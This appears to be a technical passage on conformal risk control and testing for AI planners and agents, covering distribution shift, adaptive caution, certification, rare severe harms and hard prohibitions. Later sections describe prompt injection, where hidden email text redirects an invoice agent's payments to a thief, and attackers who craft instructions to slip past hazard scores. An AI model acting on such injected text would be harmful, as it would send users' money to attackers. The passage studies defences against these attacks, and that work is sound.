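The simplest change is a different mix of the same kinds of request. Suppose a planner causes harm in 5% of requests about appliances and 0.5% of other requests. If appliances make up 10% of requests, the overall risk is 0.95%, just within a 1% budget. In a home where they make up 30%, the risk rises to 1.85%. The engineer can correct for this by giving each appliance request in the calibration set a weight of 3 and every other request a weight of 7/9, then recalibrating.

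Conformal risk control keeps its guarantee if these weights are exactly right. *Calibrated for Which Policy?* (2026) explains that this requires the outcome of an action in a given situation to have the same probabilities as before, and the old data to cover every kind of situation that can now occur. If the new home has a gas hob and the old ones had electric hobs, the old labels may understate the danger of leaving a towel beside the hob. Counting how often people mention the hob would not correct for that.

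Farinhas, Zerva and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control*, allow any kind of change but add a penalty for it. Their method is the weighted one that Gonzales and colleagues used for safety margins around people. For a loss between A and B and weights wᵢ fixed in advance, the guarantee is

E[L_{n+1}(λ̂)] ≤ α + (B − A) · Σ w̃ᵢdᵢ, where w̃ᵢ = wᵢ / (1 + Σ wⱼ).

Here dᵢ measures how much the distribution of the data would change if calibration case i and the new case swapped places. It is the total variation distance between the original and swapped distributions, which is the largest difference in the probability they assign to any one event. If the data are exchangeable, every dᵢ is zero and so the penalty is zero.

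Suppose the loss is between 0 and 1 and conditions drift slowly, so that dᵢ grows by 0.01 percentage points for each case further back. If the engineer weights the latest 999 cases equally, the penalty is 5 percentage points, and a 1% budget guarantees only that the risk is at most 6%. Using only the latest 99 cases cuts the penalty to half a percentage point, but then the planner must avoid every harm in the sample. With this drift and budget, no other weighting gives a smaller penalty. In practice the distances are usually unknown, so the engineer can't calculate the penalty and has to judge which old cases are still relevant.

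Farinhas and colleagues tested the method on a simulated stream of labelling tasks with a 20% limit on the share of labels missed. They reduced each case's weight by 1% for every step back in time. The average losses were:

| Conditions | Standard method | Weighted method |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 19.1% | 18.1% |
| Two sudden changes | 24.6% | 19.6% |
| Gradual drift | 22.5% | 18.2% |

After a sudden change, the weighted method took some time to return to the limit, though less than the standard method. For a planner, harm would be most likely during that delay.

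Reweighting also leaves less usable data. Opoku and Banahene monitor the effective sample size, (Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ². If weights shrink by 1% with each step back through the past cases, the effective sample size never exceeds 199, however long the history. If it drops to a handful because the current run resembles few past runs, the engineer should not trust the threshold.

### When the setting changes what people do

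Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues point out that people may react to a change in the robot's behaviour. If the robot keeps a larger distance, for example, people may start cutting in front of it. Calibration that changes the robot's behaviour can therefore make the calibration data out of date.

One response is to repeat the calibration until it converges. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) looks for a safety margin that is still right after people have reacted to it. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the convergence proof for iterative calibration requires a condition that keeps the reactions from growing with each round, and that the proof does not guarantee coverage after each intermediate update.

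Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, start with a setting that causes no loss and loosen it in stages. At each stage they collect new data under the current setting, λ_old, and move to the least cautious λ for which

estimated risk at λ + margin for sampling error + τ(λ_old − λ) ≤ α.

The last term allows for how people may react to the change. Suppose the budget is 1%, the current λ is 1 and τ is 2 percentage points. If the estimated risk at λ = 0.85 is 0.4% and the sampling margin is 0.3 points, the reaction term adds 2 × 0.15 = 0.3 points. The total is 1%, so the setting just passes. The engineer uses 0.85 for a while, collects data and repeats the calculation.

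With probability at least 1 − δ, every setting used along the way keeps risk within the budget. This guarantee requires τ to be larger than people's true sensitivity to the setting, which is typically unknown. Li and colleagues tested the method on predicting loan defaults. It might be harder to apply to a household robot, because the robot refuses everything at the safest setting and people may then stop giving it realistic instructions.

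### Conformal Policy Control

Conformal Policy Control, the method that Prinster and colleagues propose for moving from an old policy to a new one, relies on knowing how likely each policy is to choose any action. The expected loss under the new policy, π_new, then follows from the old policy's records:

E_new[loss] = E_old[(π_new / π_old) · loss].

An action that the new policy chooses four times as often as the old one therefore counts four times. For a request to heat some soup in a metal bowl, invented numbers with this ratio capped at β = 2 might be:

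| Action | Old policy | New policy | After the cap | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pour it into a pan and use the hob | 50% | 30% | 30% | 71% |
| Ask | 49% | 10% | 10% | 24% |
| Microwave the metal bowl | 1% | 60% | 2% | 5% |

Calibration raises β from a small value until the weighted losses, plus an allowance for the next case, would exceed the budget. The expected loss is then at most

α + max(α, B − α) · ε,

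where ε is the average relative change in β when one calibration case replaces another. With B = 1 and a 1% budget, keeping the excess below 0.1 percentage points requires β to change by no more than about 0.1% on average, so a strict budget needs a very stable calibration.

One experiment used active learning, in which a program chooses which records to label next so that its predictions improve quickly. The researchers marked some records as off limits and allowed the program to choose them at most 20% of the time. On all three datasets, which covered a robot arm, aircraft wings and medical care, the method stayed within this limit while prediction errors fell. In some cases, the errors were lower than without the limit.

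In another experiment, a small language model proposed sequences in a task that imitates the design of biological molecules. Without control, the share of invalid sequences soon rose above 80%. Conformal Policy Control kept that share near the chosen limit. With limits above 60%, the model also found slightly better sequences than it did without control, probably because it wasted fewer attempts.

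These results show that limiting risk doesn't have to slow learning. They are weaker evidence about robots, because the violations were artificial and a 60% limit would be far too high if the violations were fires.

The guarantee also assumes that the mix of instructions and how the environment responds to each action stay the same. It covers the change in the planner's behaviour but not how people respond to that change. If users start giving the improved robot more ambitious jobs, the old records no longer represent the jobs it does.

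### Adjusting caution after each loss

A planner can avoid assumptions about the data by changing its caution as it works. In *Conformal Decision Theory*, Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues do this with a one-line rule. Written so that a larger λ means more caution, it is

λ_{t+1} = λ_t + η(ℓ_t − α),

where ℓ_t is the loss at step t, between 0 and 1, and η > 0 sets the size of the adjustments. Caution rises after a loss above α and falls after a smaller one.

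The method assumes that some setting, λ_safe, is safe enough. If λ stays at or above it for K steps in a row, the average loss over those steps must be at most α. K allows for a robot that needs time to slow down or turn. As long as λ_1 does not start more than η above λ_safe, the average loss over the first t steps, for any t ≥ K, is at most

α + ((λ_safe − λ_1)/η + K) / t.

Each loss above α raises λ. Summing the updates gives a total excess loss of (λ_{t+1} − λ_1)/η after t steps. Since λ can never rise more than Kη above λ_safe, this total stays bounded as t grows. The bound holds for cases in any order and from any source, even an adversary.

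For example, a kitchen planner with α = 1% and η = 0.1 might start at λ = 0.5 and refuse every instruction once λ reaches 1, so K = 1. Each harm raises λ by 0.099, and each harmless instruction lowers it by 0.001. The bound on the average harm rate after t instructions is 1% + 6/t, which allows up to seven harms in the first 100 instructions and does not fall to 2% until 600.

Lekeufack and colleagues tested the rule on a recorded scene of pedestrians crossing a busy area. λ set the penalty for being close to people, and the target was an average distance of at least 2 m from the nearest person. The main comparison was a planner that adjusted the size of prediction sets around people and avoided those sets:

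| Planner | Time to goal | Collision | Closest approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty for closeness | 8.6 s | yes | 0.16 m |
| Adaptive prediction sets | 24.7–27.2 s | yes | 0.08–0.80 m |
| Conformal controller, η = 50 | 20.0 s | yes | 0.61 m |
| Conformal controller, η = 100 to 1,000 | 16.2–17.4 s | no | 1.12–1.27 m |
| Fixed large penalty | never arrived | no | 2.27 m |

The controller was faster because it ignored prediction errors about people who were not in its way, whereas prediction sets grew after any error and often blocked the robot. But the result comes from one scene, and the recorded pedestrians could not react to the robot.

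The results also show that a guarantee on a long-run average is weak. The theorem holds for any positive η, yet the robot collided when η was 50. Even in the runs without collisions, the robot was within 2 m of someone more than a tenth of the time, although its average distance was well above the target.

The main objection is that the rule adjusts to harm only after it has happened. While nothing goes wrong, λ keeps falling, so the robot becomes less cautious until it does harm or reaches a setting where it always acts. This is acceptable when failures do little harm. In one of the paper's simulations, a robot adjusted the speed of a conveyor belt so that on average it failed to grasp at most 5% of the items. The rule would treat a fire in the same way as a dropped item, but the robot could not make up for a fire by being careful afterwards.

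### A guarantee at every moment

A hospital that allows errors in at most 5% of released answers cannot make up for a cluster of early mistakes with a good record later. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, use this example to argue against long-run averages. Their method holds every proposal back until there is enough evidence to release some of them:

1. List several thresholds on an uncertainty score. A proposal passes a threshold if its score is at or below it.
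2. Start each threshold with a wealth of 1 and bet on live cases that it is safe, as in the sequential version of learn then test.
3. Certify a threshold when its wealth reaches a set limit. With 15 thresholds and δ = 5%, the limit is 600.
4. Release new proposals that pass the loosest certified threshold. If no threshold is certified, release nothing.

An unsafe threshold has at most a 1/600 chance of ever reaching a wealth of 600. The model may change between rounds, as long as each score is fixed before the outcome is known. The budget applies to released answers, so holding back more proposals does not dilute the error rate.

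With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the following holds at every moment at once:

error rate among released answers ≤ α + allowance for drift + a term that shrinks roughly as 1/√N,

where N is the number of answers released so far. The last term is unavoidable. If the first released answer is wrong, the error rate at that moment is 100%.

The proof assumes that errors become more common as the uncertainty score rises, and that a safe threshold stays safe while its certificate is in force. It also assumes that an automatic checker's verdicts are correct. The checker must also judge the proposals that the system holds back, or the looser thresholds would never gain wealth. For a robot, the checker would have to determine whether an action the robot never took would have caused harm.

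The error rate among released answers stayed within the limit in all 480 test streams of medical, legal, financial and other questions, and in all 100 streams where the model kept learning between rounds. Khosravi and Huo then put questions in unusual orders to imitate changing conditions. The error rate stayed within the limit in all 160 of these streams, but the system released no answers in 9 of the 16 conditions. This contradicts their claim that the method released some answers in every condition. Standard conformal risk control also released no answers in 9 conditions, and it exceeded the limit in 4.

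The budgets in the main tests ranged from 5% to 40%, and a strict safety budget would be much harder to meet. With a 1% budget, 15 thresholds and δ = 5%, the published betting rule needs about 63,000 correct proposals in a row to certify a threshold. With the largest permitted bets, about 1,270 would be enough, but the rule's bets are much smaller than that when the budget is small.

A certificate can go out of date if conditions get worse. Another version of the method therefore cancels all certificates on a fixed schedule and starts again. Khosravi and Huo suggest restarting every 1,000 to 2,000 rounds, or every 200 to 500 if the model changes quickly, and say that recertifying takes about 100 to 400 rounds. Under the shortest schedule, the system might never act. With a 1% budget, it would not act under any of these schedules unless it could also count earlier calibration cases.

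### People who choose instructions to defeat the check

A 1% risk budget applies to instructions drawn at random from the same source as the calibration cases. An instruction deliberately written to get a low hazard score does not come from that source, so the planner's certificate does not cover it. If the instruction works once, it may work every time, so the harm rate for the attacker's instructions could be 100% while the certificate remains valid for everyone else.

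Reweighting does not help because the calibration set contains few or no instructions like the attacker's to give more weight to. In the bound of Farinhas and colleagues, the distances dᵢ could be close to 1. The guaranteed limit on a loss between 0 and 1 would then be close to or above 1, so it would rule out little or nothing.

Li and colleagues say their method guards against strategic manipulation, such as loan applicants changing their spending to suit a bank's rules. The method assumes that a small change in the threshold changes losses only slightly. That may be reasonable for a large population of borrowers but not for one determined attacker. Khosravi and Huo call the unusual orders in their tests adversarial, but these contain ordinary questions that nobody wrote to fool the score.

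Conformal decision theory's guarantee holds against an attacker, but it limits only the average harm. In the kitchen example, the bound allows seven harms in the first 100 instructions, and the attacker can choose which ones. The robot can respond only by becoming more cautious with everyone.

An engineer can add known attacks to the calibration set and give them a separate budget. That budget covers attacks drawn from the same collection, but not a new attack designed by someone who sees that the old ones no longer work.

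Protection against a new attack has to come from limits that apply to every instruction, whatever its score. If a payment service refuses to send more than €50 without approval on a separate device, a successful attack on the agent can take at most €50 per unapproved payment. Similarly, a locked hob stays off even if the planner rates lighting it as safe with complete confidence.

### What monitoring and recalibration can restore

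Monitoring can show that a guarantee has probably stopped applying. Prinster and colleagues suggest conformal martingales, which are running bets that new cases no longer resemble the calibration cases. A monitor can track the hazard scores without harm labels, and it will detect if requests about appliances become more common. Detecting a change that makes the actions more dangerous but leaves the scores the same, as with the gas hob, requires harm labels on new cases.

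Detecting a rise in the harm rate is slow when harms are rare. Suppose a planner's harm rate doubles from 1% to 2%. A monitor that bets on exactly this change doubles its wealth after each harm and loses about 1% of it after each harmless instruction. It needs about 765 labelled instructions on average to reach a wealth of 20, the usual threshold for a 5% chance of a false alarm. By then the planner has caused about 15 harms, roughly twice as many as its budget allows.

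The Brier score, the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, may give an earlier warning. Khosravi and Huo recommend tracking it and restarting certification early if it stays more than 20% above its starting level. This is a rule of thumb without a guarantee.

Recalibrating on new cases restores the guarantee for conditions like those in which the engineer collected those cases. The learn then test method requires 299 cases for a 1% budget, which a household robot that receives 20 instructions a day needs about 15 days to collect. For the guarantee to hold, conditions must stay stable during that time and afterwards.

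Each recalibration with learn then test also brings a new chance of certifying an unsafe setting. If δ is 5% each time, 20 recalibrations could certify one unsafe setting on average. To keep the total chance within δ, Khosravi and Huo give 61% of δ to the first period, 15% to the second, 7% to the third and so on. Because the shares shrink, later periods need stronger evidence to certify a setting.

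While the engineer collects new cases, the planner needs a setting that does not rely on the old ones. In the home with the new gas hob, the robot could require approval from someone with authority over safety before each use of the hob, and fetch drinks as before.

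## Rare and severe harm

A planner can stay within a limit on average harm and still occasionally start a fire. Tests may not reveal this. A planner that starts a fire on one instruction in 1,000 has an 87% chance of getting through a test of 142 instructions without starting one.

### What zero failures prove

CATWAY executed none of the 142 unsafe instructions in Derner's tests. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)¹⁴², which falls to 5% when p is about 2.1%. At 95% confidence, the tests rule out only failure rates above 2.1%. For more than about 30 trials, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same limit. All six model configurations judged the same instructions, and wording that misleads one may mislead the others. Pooling their 852 decisions would lower the limit to 0.35%, but only if the decisions were independent.

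Certifying a failure rate of at most 0.1% at δ = 0.05 takes 2,995 trials without a failure. With one failure, it takes about 4,740 trials, and with two, about 6,300. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for certifying control policies learned by trial and error, suggests adding trials only while certification still looks feasible. This saves effort but requires a sequential test, which accounts for repeated checks of the results during testing.

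Near-copies of a test add little evidence. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes a set of 52 driving scenarios, of which only four were distinct. The other 48 differed from those four only in objects that were irrelevant to the vehicle's driving policy. Passing 52 independent scenarios would put an upper bound of 5.6% on the failure rate, but passing four puts the bound at 53%.

A clean test record is also evidence about single attempts, and some users will try again. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride et al., 2026) considers an agent that must pass several milestones to complete a dangerous task, such as setting up its own infrastructure. Suppose testers start the agent ten times at each of four milestones and it fails every time. If each failure sends the agent back to the beginning, this record shows with 97.5% confidence that the agent has at most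 a 1% chance of finishing the task within 169 attempts, where each try at a milestone counts as one attempt. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same 1% limit holds for only 10 attempts. Both figures depend on the agent being no more likely to pass any milestone in real use than in the tests. A user who rewords a refused request until one step succeeds, then moves on to the next, is closer to the case where the agent keeps its progress.

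Engineers usually fix the failures that tests reveal, which leaves the kinds that no test has shown. The Good-Turing method estimates the chance that the next trial brings a new kind of failure by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of trials. Three such kinds in 1,000 trials suggest a chance of about 0.3%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into an upper limit on that chance, which developers can check after every trial, stopping once it is low enough. On records of coding agents, this limit was tighter than one based on the Good-Turing estimate. It does not measure how much damage a new kind of failure would do.

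### Testing where failures are likely

If one instruction in 1,000 is hazardous, collecting 142 hazardous ones takes about 142,000 instructions from ordinary use. Testers therefore write hazardous instructions or simulate dangerous situations.

The overall failure rate on such an enriched set depends on the mix of instructions the testers chose, so they should report the failure rate on hazardous instructions alone. Suppose 300 of 1,000 test instructions are hazardous and the planner executes six of them, or 2%. At that rate, it would cause harm on 0.002% of all instructions in a home where 0.1% are hazardous, and on 0.02% in a home where 1% are.

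Importance sampling applies the same correction to each simulated case. As *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) explains, the simulator concentrates on situations likely to end in failure, and weights then correct for this. The weight of a case is

probability in real use / probability in the test.

Suppose a robot carries hot oil across a floor that is wet on 0.1% of real trips but on half of the 1,000 simulated trips. Each wet trip gets a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, and each dry trip gets 0.999/0.5 = 1.998. If the robot spills oil on 40 wet trips and no dry ones, the estimated spill rate on real trips is 40 × 0.002 / 1,000, or 0.008%, although it spilled on 4% of the simulated trips.

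A single spill on a dry trip would raise this estimate by 0.2 percentage points, 25 times as much as the 40 wet spills together. The 500 dry trips without a spill show only that the dry rate is below about 0.6%, so the overall rate remains uncertain even though the test measures spills on wet floors well. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) notes that such estimates are correct on average, but that it is hard to say how far to trust them with few simulations. It proposes an estimator with a finite-sample limit on the error.

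Conformal risk control can use weights too. Feng and colleagues weight CORA's calibration steps by how often people use each app, and choose the threshold so that

(Σ wᵢLᵢ + w_max) / (Σ wᵢ + w_max) ≤ α.

The new case counts as a harm with the largest possible weight, w_max. If the weights average 1 and the largest is 10, a 1% budget needs at least 990 cases instead of 99. Feng and colleagues cap the weights, which limits how many extra cases are needed, but *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* warns that capping large weights generally biases the estimated risk. Feng and colleagues do not claim that their version restores the full guarantee.

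Testers who only want to find failures do not need the weights, because engineers can fix a failure without knowing its exact frequency. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applied two sampling methods of this kind to a commercial self-driving truck system and found rare failures where ordinary random testing found none.

Simulators are also imperfect. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) runs a few trials both in simulation and on a real robot, and uses the differences to correct a much larger set of simulations. This reduced the number of real trials needed to estimate average performance by 20% to 25%. The method would help less with fires, because 50 paired trials that all end harmlessly cannot show whether the simulator fails to reproduce a fire that happens once in 1,000 trips.

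### Separate limits for each kind of harm

Suppose an agent pays 1,000 invoices, and each payment has ten fields, one of which is the payee. In 50 cases, hidden text in an email changes the payee, and the agent pays a thief. Only 50 of the 10,000 fields (0.5%) are wrong, so the agent meets a 1% limit on field errors even though 5% of its payments went to thieves.

Rahman and colleagues prove that a controller calibrated only on the total number of violations cannot prevent them from concentrating in high-risk fields without becoming much stricter. They construct two situations with the same risk scores and the same total. In one, every violation is in a high-risk field such as the payee, and in the other, every violation is in ordinary text. The controller's data are the same in both, so it must be strict enough for the worse one. If payees are a tenth of all fields, limiting wrong payees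 to 1% requires limiting violations across all fields to 0.1%, even when nobody is attacking the payees.

Their alternative, published in July 2026, calibrates each kind of field separately:

1. Give every field a role, such as target (a recipient or account), credential, command or content.
2. Score how much more closely the field's value resembles untrusted text than the user's own request.
3. Use conformal risk control to choose a threshold for each role that keeps violations within that role's budget.
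4. If a field's score exceeds its threshold, restore a trusted value if there is one. Otherwise, hold the call back or escalate.

Controlling risk separately for each role takes more data because each role needs its own cases. A 1% budget needs 99 fields per role. If a role makes up 1% of all fields, finding 99 of them takes about 9,900 randomly sampled fields. To certify six roles at once with δ = 5%, each role needs 477 fields without a violation. The calibration sets had 145 to 531 target fields per model, enough for a 1% budget on average. Credentials were so rare that all six models together supplied only about 91, which supports a limit of about 3% at 95% confidence. Fields from the same task may also be related, so these counts can overstate the evidence. When tasks have several fields with the same role, Rahman and colleagues recommend treating each task as one case, with a loss of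 1 if the method lets through a violation in any of those fields.

Because credentials were scarce, they were pooled with other high-risk fields. The medical system in *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* is stricter. When it has too few cases of the condition for calibration, the threshold becomes infinite and the system releases no patient as low-risk. An agent could similarly send every password field to a person until it had enough cases for calibration. This would be slower, but it would avoid a pooled average that could hide stolen passwords.

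The main comparison replayed recorded runs of six older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The results in percent were:

| Method | Successful attacks | Tasks completed, rejecting flagged calls | Tasks completed, restoring trusted values | Harmless fields blocked or changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 39.7 | 35.1 | 35.1 | 0.0 |
| Conformal threshold, total budget | 6.0 | 27.4 | 35.0 | 16.4 |
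| Fixed threshold for each field | 2.1 | 27.2 | 32.3 | 6.6 |
| Separate conformal threshold for each role | 0.0 | 9.9 | 25.2 | 30.6 |

Separate thresholds stopped every attack, but the agents completed fewer tasks. The method with a total budget had a looser limit of 10%, which explains part of its higher attack rate. The researchers did not rerun the agents, so the figures do not include any recovery after a blocked call.

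Grouping by role mattered more than conformal calibration. Rahman and colleagues tested the thresholds, without changing them, under eight new combinations of models and attacks. Separate thresholds for each role, whether conformal or fixed, stayed within a 2% budget every time, while a single conformal threshold did so in 57.5% of cases. Conformal calibration helped after the researchers recalibrated for the new conditions, meeting the budget in 97.5% of cases, compared with 89.4% for the fixed thresholds.

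When the detector is weak, staying within the risk budget means blocking or changing many harmless fields. When attackers kept the exact account number out of the text, the recalibrated method let violations through in only 0.04% of target fields, but it blocked or changed 84% of harmless fields. The guarantee covers only the values in the fields, so an agent could still choose the wrong tool, skip a necessary step or do things in the wrong order.

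### Averaging the worst outcomes

Even within one kind of harm, an average treats many small losses and one large loss alike. With the earlier losses of 0.01 for a wrong drink, 0.2 for a ruined microwave and 1 for a fire, these three planners have the same average loss over 100 instructions:

| Outcome of 100 instructions | Average loss | Average of the worst 5% | Average of the worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
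| 100 wrong drinks | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 5 ruined microwaves | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 fire | 0.01 | 0.20 | 1.00 |

The last two columns show conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss over the worst outcomes, which make up a chosen share s of all outcomes. With s = 5%, one fire and five ruined microwaves have the same CVaR, because the fire is averaged with four harmless outcomes. With s = 1%, the average covers only the fire, so the fire has the higher CVaR.

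CVaR can also be written as

CVaR = min over t of { t + E[max(0, L − t)] / s }.

For the planner that starts a fire, t = 0 gives 0.01/0.05 = 0.2, as in the table. If every loss is 0 or 1 and the harm rate is below s, CVaR is the harm rate divided by s. Limiting CVaR is then the same as setting a stricter limit on the average loss, so CVaR is useful mainly when harms differ in severity.

*Conformal Risk Training* (Yeh, Christianson et al., 2025) uses this formula to control CVaR. The engineer fixes t without using the calibration data, replaces each loss L with t + max(0, L − t)/s, and applies conformal risk control to the new losses. The new loss still never rises with caution, so the usual proof works. But dividing by s makes the largest possible loss much larger, which increases the number of calibration cases needed. With B = 1, limiting the average loss to 0.1 takes at least 9 cases.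 Limiting the average of the worst 5% to 0.1 takes 199, and for the worst 1% it takes 999.

A planner with a poor risk score can meet such a limit only by refusing often. Yeh and colleagues therefore include calibration in training. They split each batch of training data in two, set the threshold on one half and measure performance on the other. They then update the model's parameters to improve performance at that threshold. After training, they set the final threshold on fresh calibration data.

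They tested the training on two problems outside robotics. In images of polyps, it reduced false positives by 23% to 42% on average while keeping the share of missed polyp pixels within its limit. For a battery used to trade electricity, it raised profits by 7.2% to 22.6% compared with calibration alone, under the same limits on the CVaR of financial losses. The guarantee on the battery's losses depends on a maximum loss that the researchers took from past data, and future losses could exceed it.

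If conditions keep changing, the planner can adjust its caution after each loss, as conformal decision theory does. *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) extends that approach to CVaR. Its limit on the excess over the target shrinks in proportion to 1/√T over T steps, compared with 1/T for an ordinary average, because a system observes the worst outcomes least often. The limit may therefore still be loose in a robot's first week, when the robot could already cause severe harm such as a fire.

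### Conformal spectral risk control

Eom and Ersal apply this kind of limit to driving in *Distribution-Free Risk-Aware Planning and Control Under Uncertainty Using Conformal Spectral Risk Control*, from June 2026. A spectral risk measure is a weighted average in which a worse outcome never counts for less than a milder one. CVaR is the case where the worst share s gets a weight of 1/s and everything else gets zero. In general,

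risk = E[L · φ(F(L))],

where F(L) is the share of outcomes with a loss of at most L, and φ is the weight for that rank. Calibration weights each past loss in this way and chooses the smallest λ for which the weighted average, with an allowance for the new case, is within the limit.

In the driving tests, λ was a buffer in metres around the predicted position of an obstacle, and the loss was the prediction error minus λ. Keeping the CVaR of the worst 10% at or below zero requires a buffer at least as large as the average of the worst 10% of errors. An ordinary conformal buffer with 90% coverage would need to be only about as large as the smallest of those errors, however large the others were.

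The method guarantees that the spectral risk, averaged over cases like those in the calibration set, stays within the limit. The guarantee requires exchangeable cases, a continuous loss with a known maximum, and the true function F. Nobody knows F, so Eom and Ersal estimate it from 100 separate cases. Using 1,000 cases made no meaningful difference, but the proof does not cover an estimated F. The proof also relies on a result for weights that depend on the prediction, whereas these weights depend on the loss, which nobody knows until afterwards. The paper does not prove that the result still applies. The guarantee is therefore less secure than that of ordinary conformal risk control.

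The simulations gave the vehicle misleading information about obstacles. In the main test, an obstacle moved towards the vehicle while the predictions were off by half a metre in each direction. The comparison planner also limited CVaR, but it estimated the risk from its own biased predictions. Over 1,000 runs, the results were:

| | Comparison planner | With calibrated buffer |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that broke the risk limit | 52.9% | 6.0% |
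| Runs that avoided the obstacle | 67.5% | 100% |
| Average computing time per plan | 105 ms | 50 ms |

The remaining violations did not lead to collisions. They can occur because the guarantee averages over all obstacle paths, so the risk on a particular path may be higher. The comparison shows the value of calibrating on real errors, but the researchers did not test an ordinary conformal buffer, so it does not show that CVaR is better than one.

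*Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection* (2026) uses CVaR only to assess possible routes, treating low clearances as bad outcomes. Conformal calibration on observed outcomes then corrects for errors in the predictions and in the choice of route. Because calibration comes afterward, CVaR itself doesn't need a guarantee.

### Budgets and fixed prohibitions

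For some harms, any risk budget above zero seems wrong, and there is also a practical reason to prohibit them outright. Showing that a robot starts a fire on at most one instruction in a million takes about three million trials without a fire. One household robot given 20 instructions a day would take about 410 years to complete those trials. A fleet of 1,000 robots would take only 150 days, but 1,000 households would be living with uncertified robots in the meantime. Budgets suit mistakes people can correct, such as bringing the wrong drink, but not fatal fires.

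The case for budgets is that a rule with an unknown failure rate may protect less than it appears to. For example, the rule "Never put metal in the microwave" works only if the robot recognises metal. Rahman and colleagues show that as a role's budget approaches zero, their method becomes a rule that blocks every field the detector flags, but whatever the detector misses still gets through. In their tests, two imitations of fixed-rule security systems let through 1.0% and 2.1% of attacks, and the stricter one blocked or changed 44.8% of harmless fields. The real systems may do better, because they track where each value came from instead of inferring it from the wording.

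A prohibition is strongest when hardware or simple software can enforce it without interpreting language or images. A heat sensor can cut the power to a hob at a set temperature, and a bank can refuse any payee not on an approved list. If a prohibition depends on a model's judgement of what is dangerous, it is another risk threshold, and engineers should measure how often it fails.

Combining prohibitions with budgets can also reduce risk further, because the probabilities of independent failures multiply. Suppose tests certify that a planner creates a fire hazard on at most 0.1% of instructions, and that a separate heat cut-off fails at most 0.1% of the time when needed. If the two fail independently, fires happen on at most one instruction in a million. Supporting this limit takes two sets of 2,995 trials without a failure, instead of three million trials, with at most a 10% chance that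 the tests wrongly certify either 0.1% limit. But if the planner and the cut-off use the same camera, steam on the lens could make both fail at once, and the only proven limit on fires would be 0.1%.

The invoice agent could combine the methods in a similar way. The bank refuses payees who are not on the approved list unless someone confirms them on a separate device. Role budgets limit errors in the remaining fields, and a CVaR limit on the amounts lost keeps many small errors from hiding a large one. If a thief gets onto the approved list, a fixed cap still limits the size of each payment.
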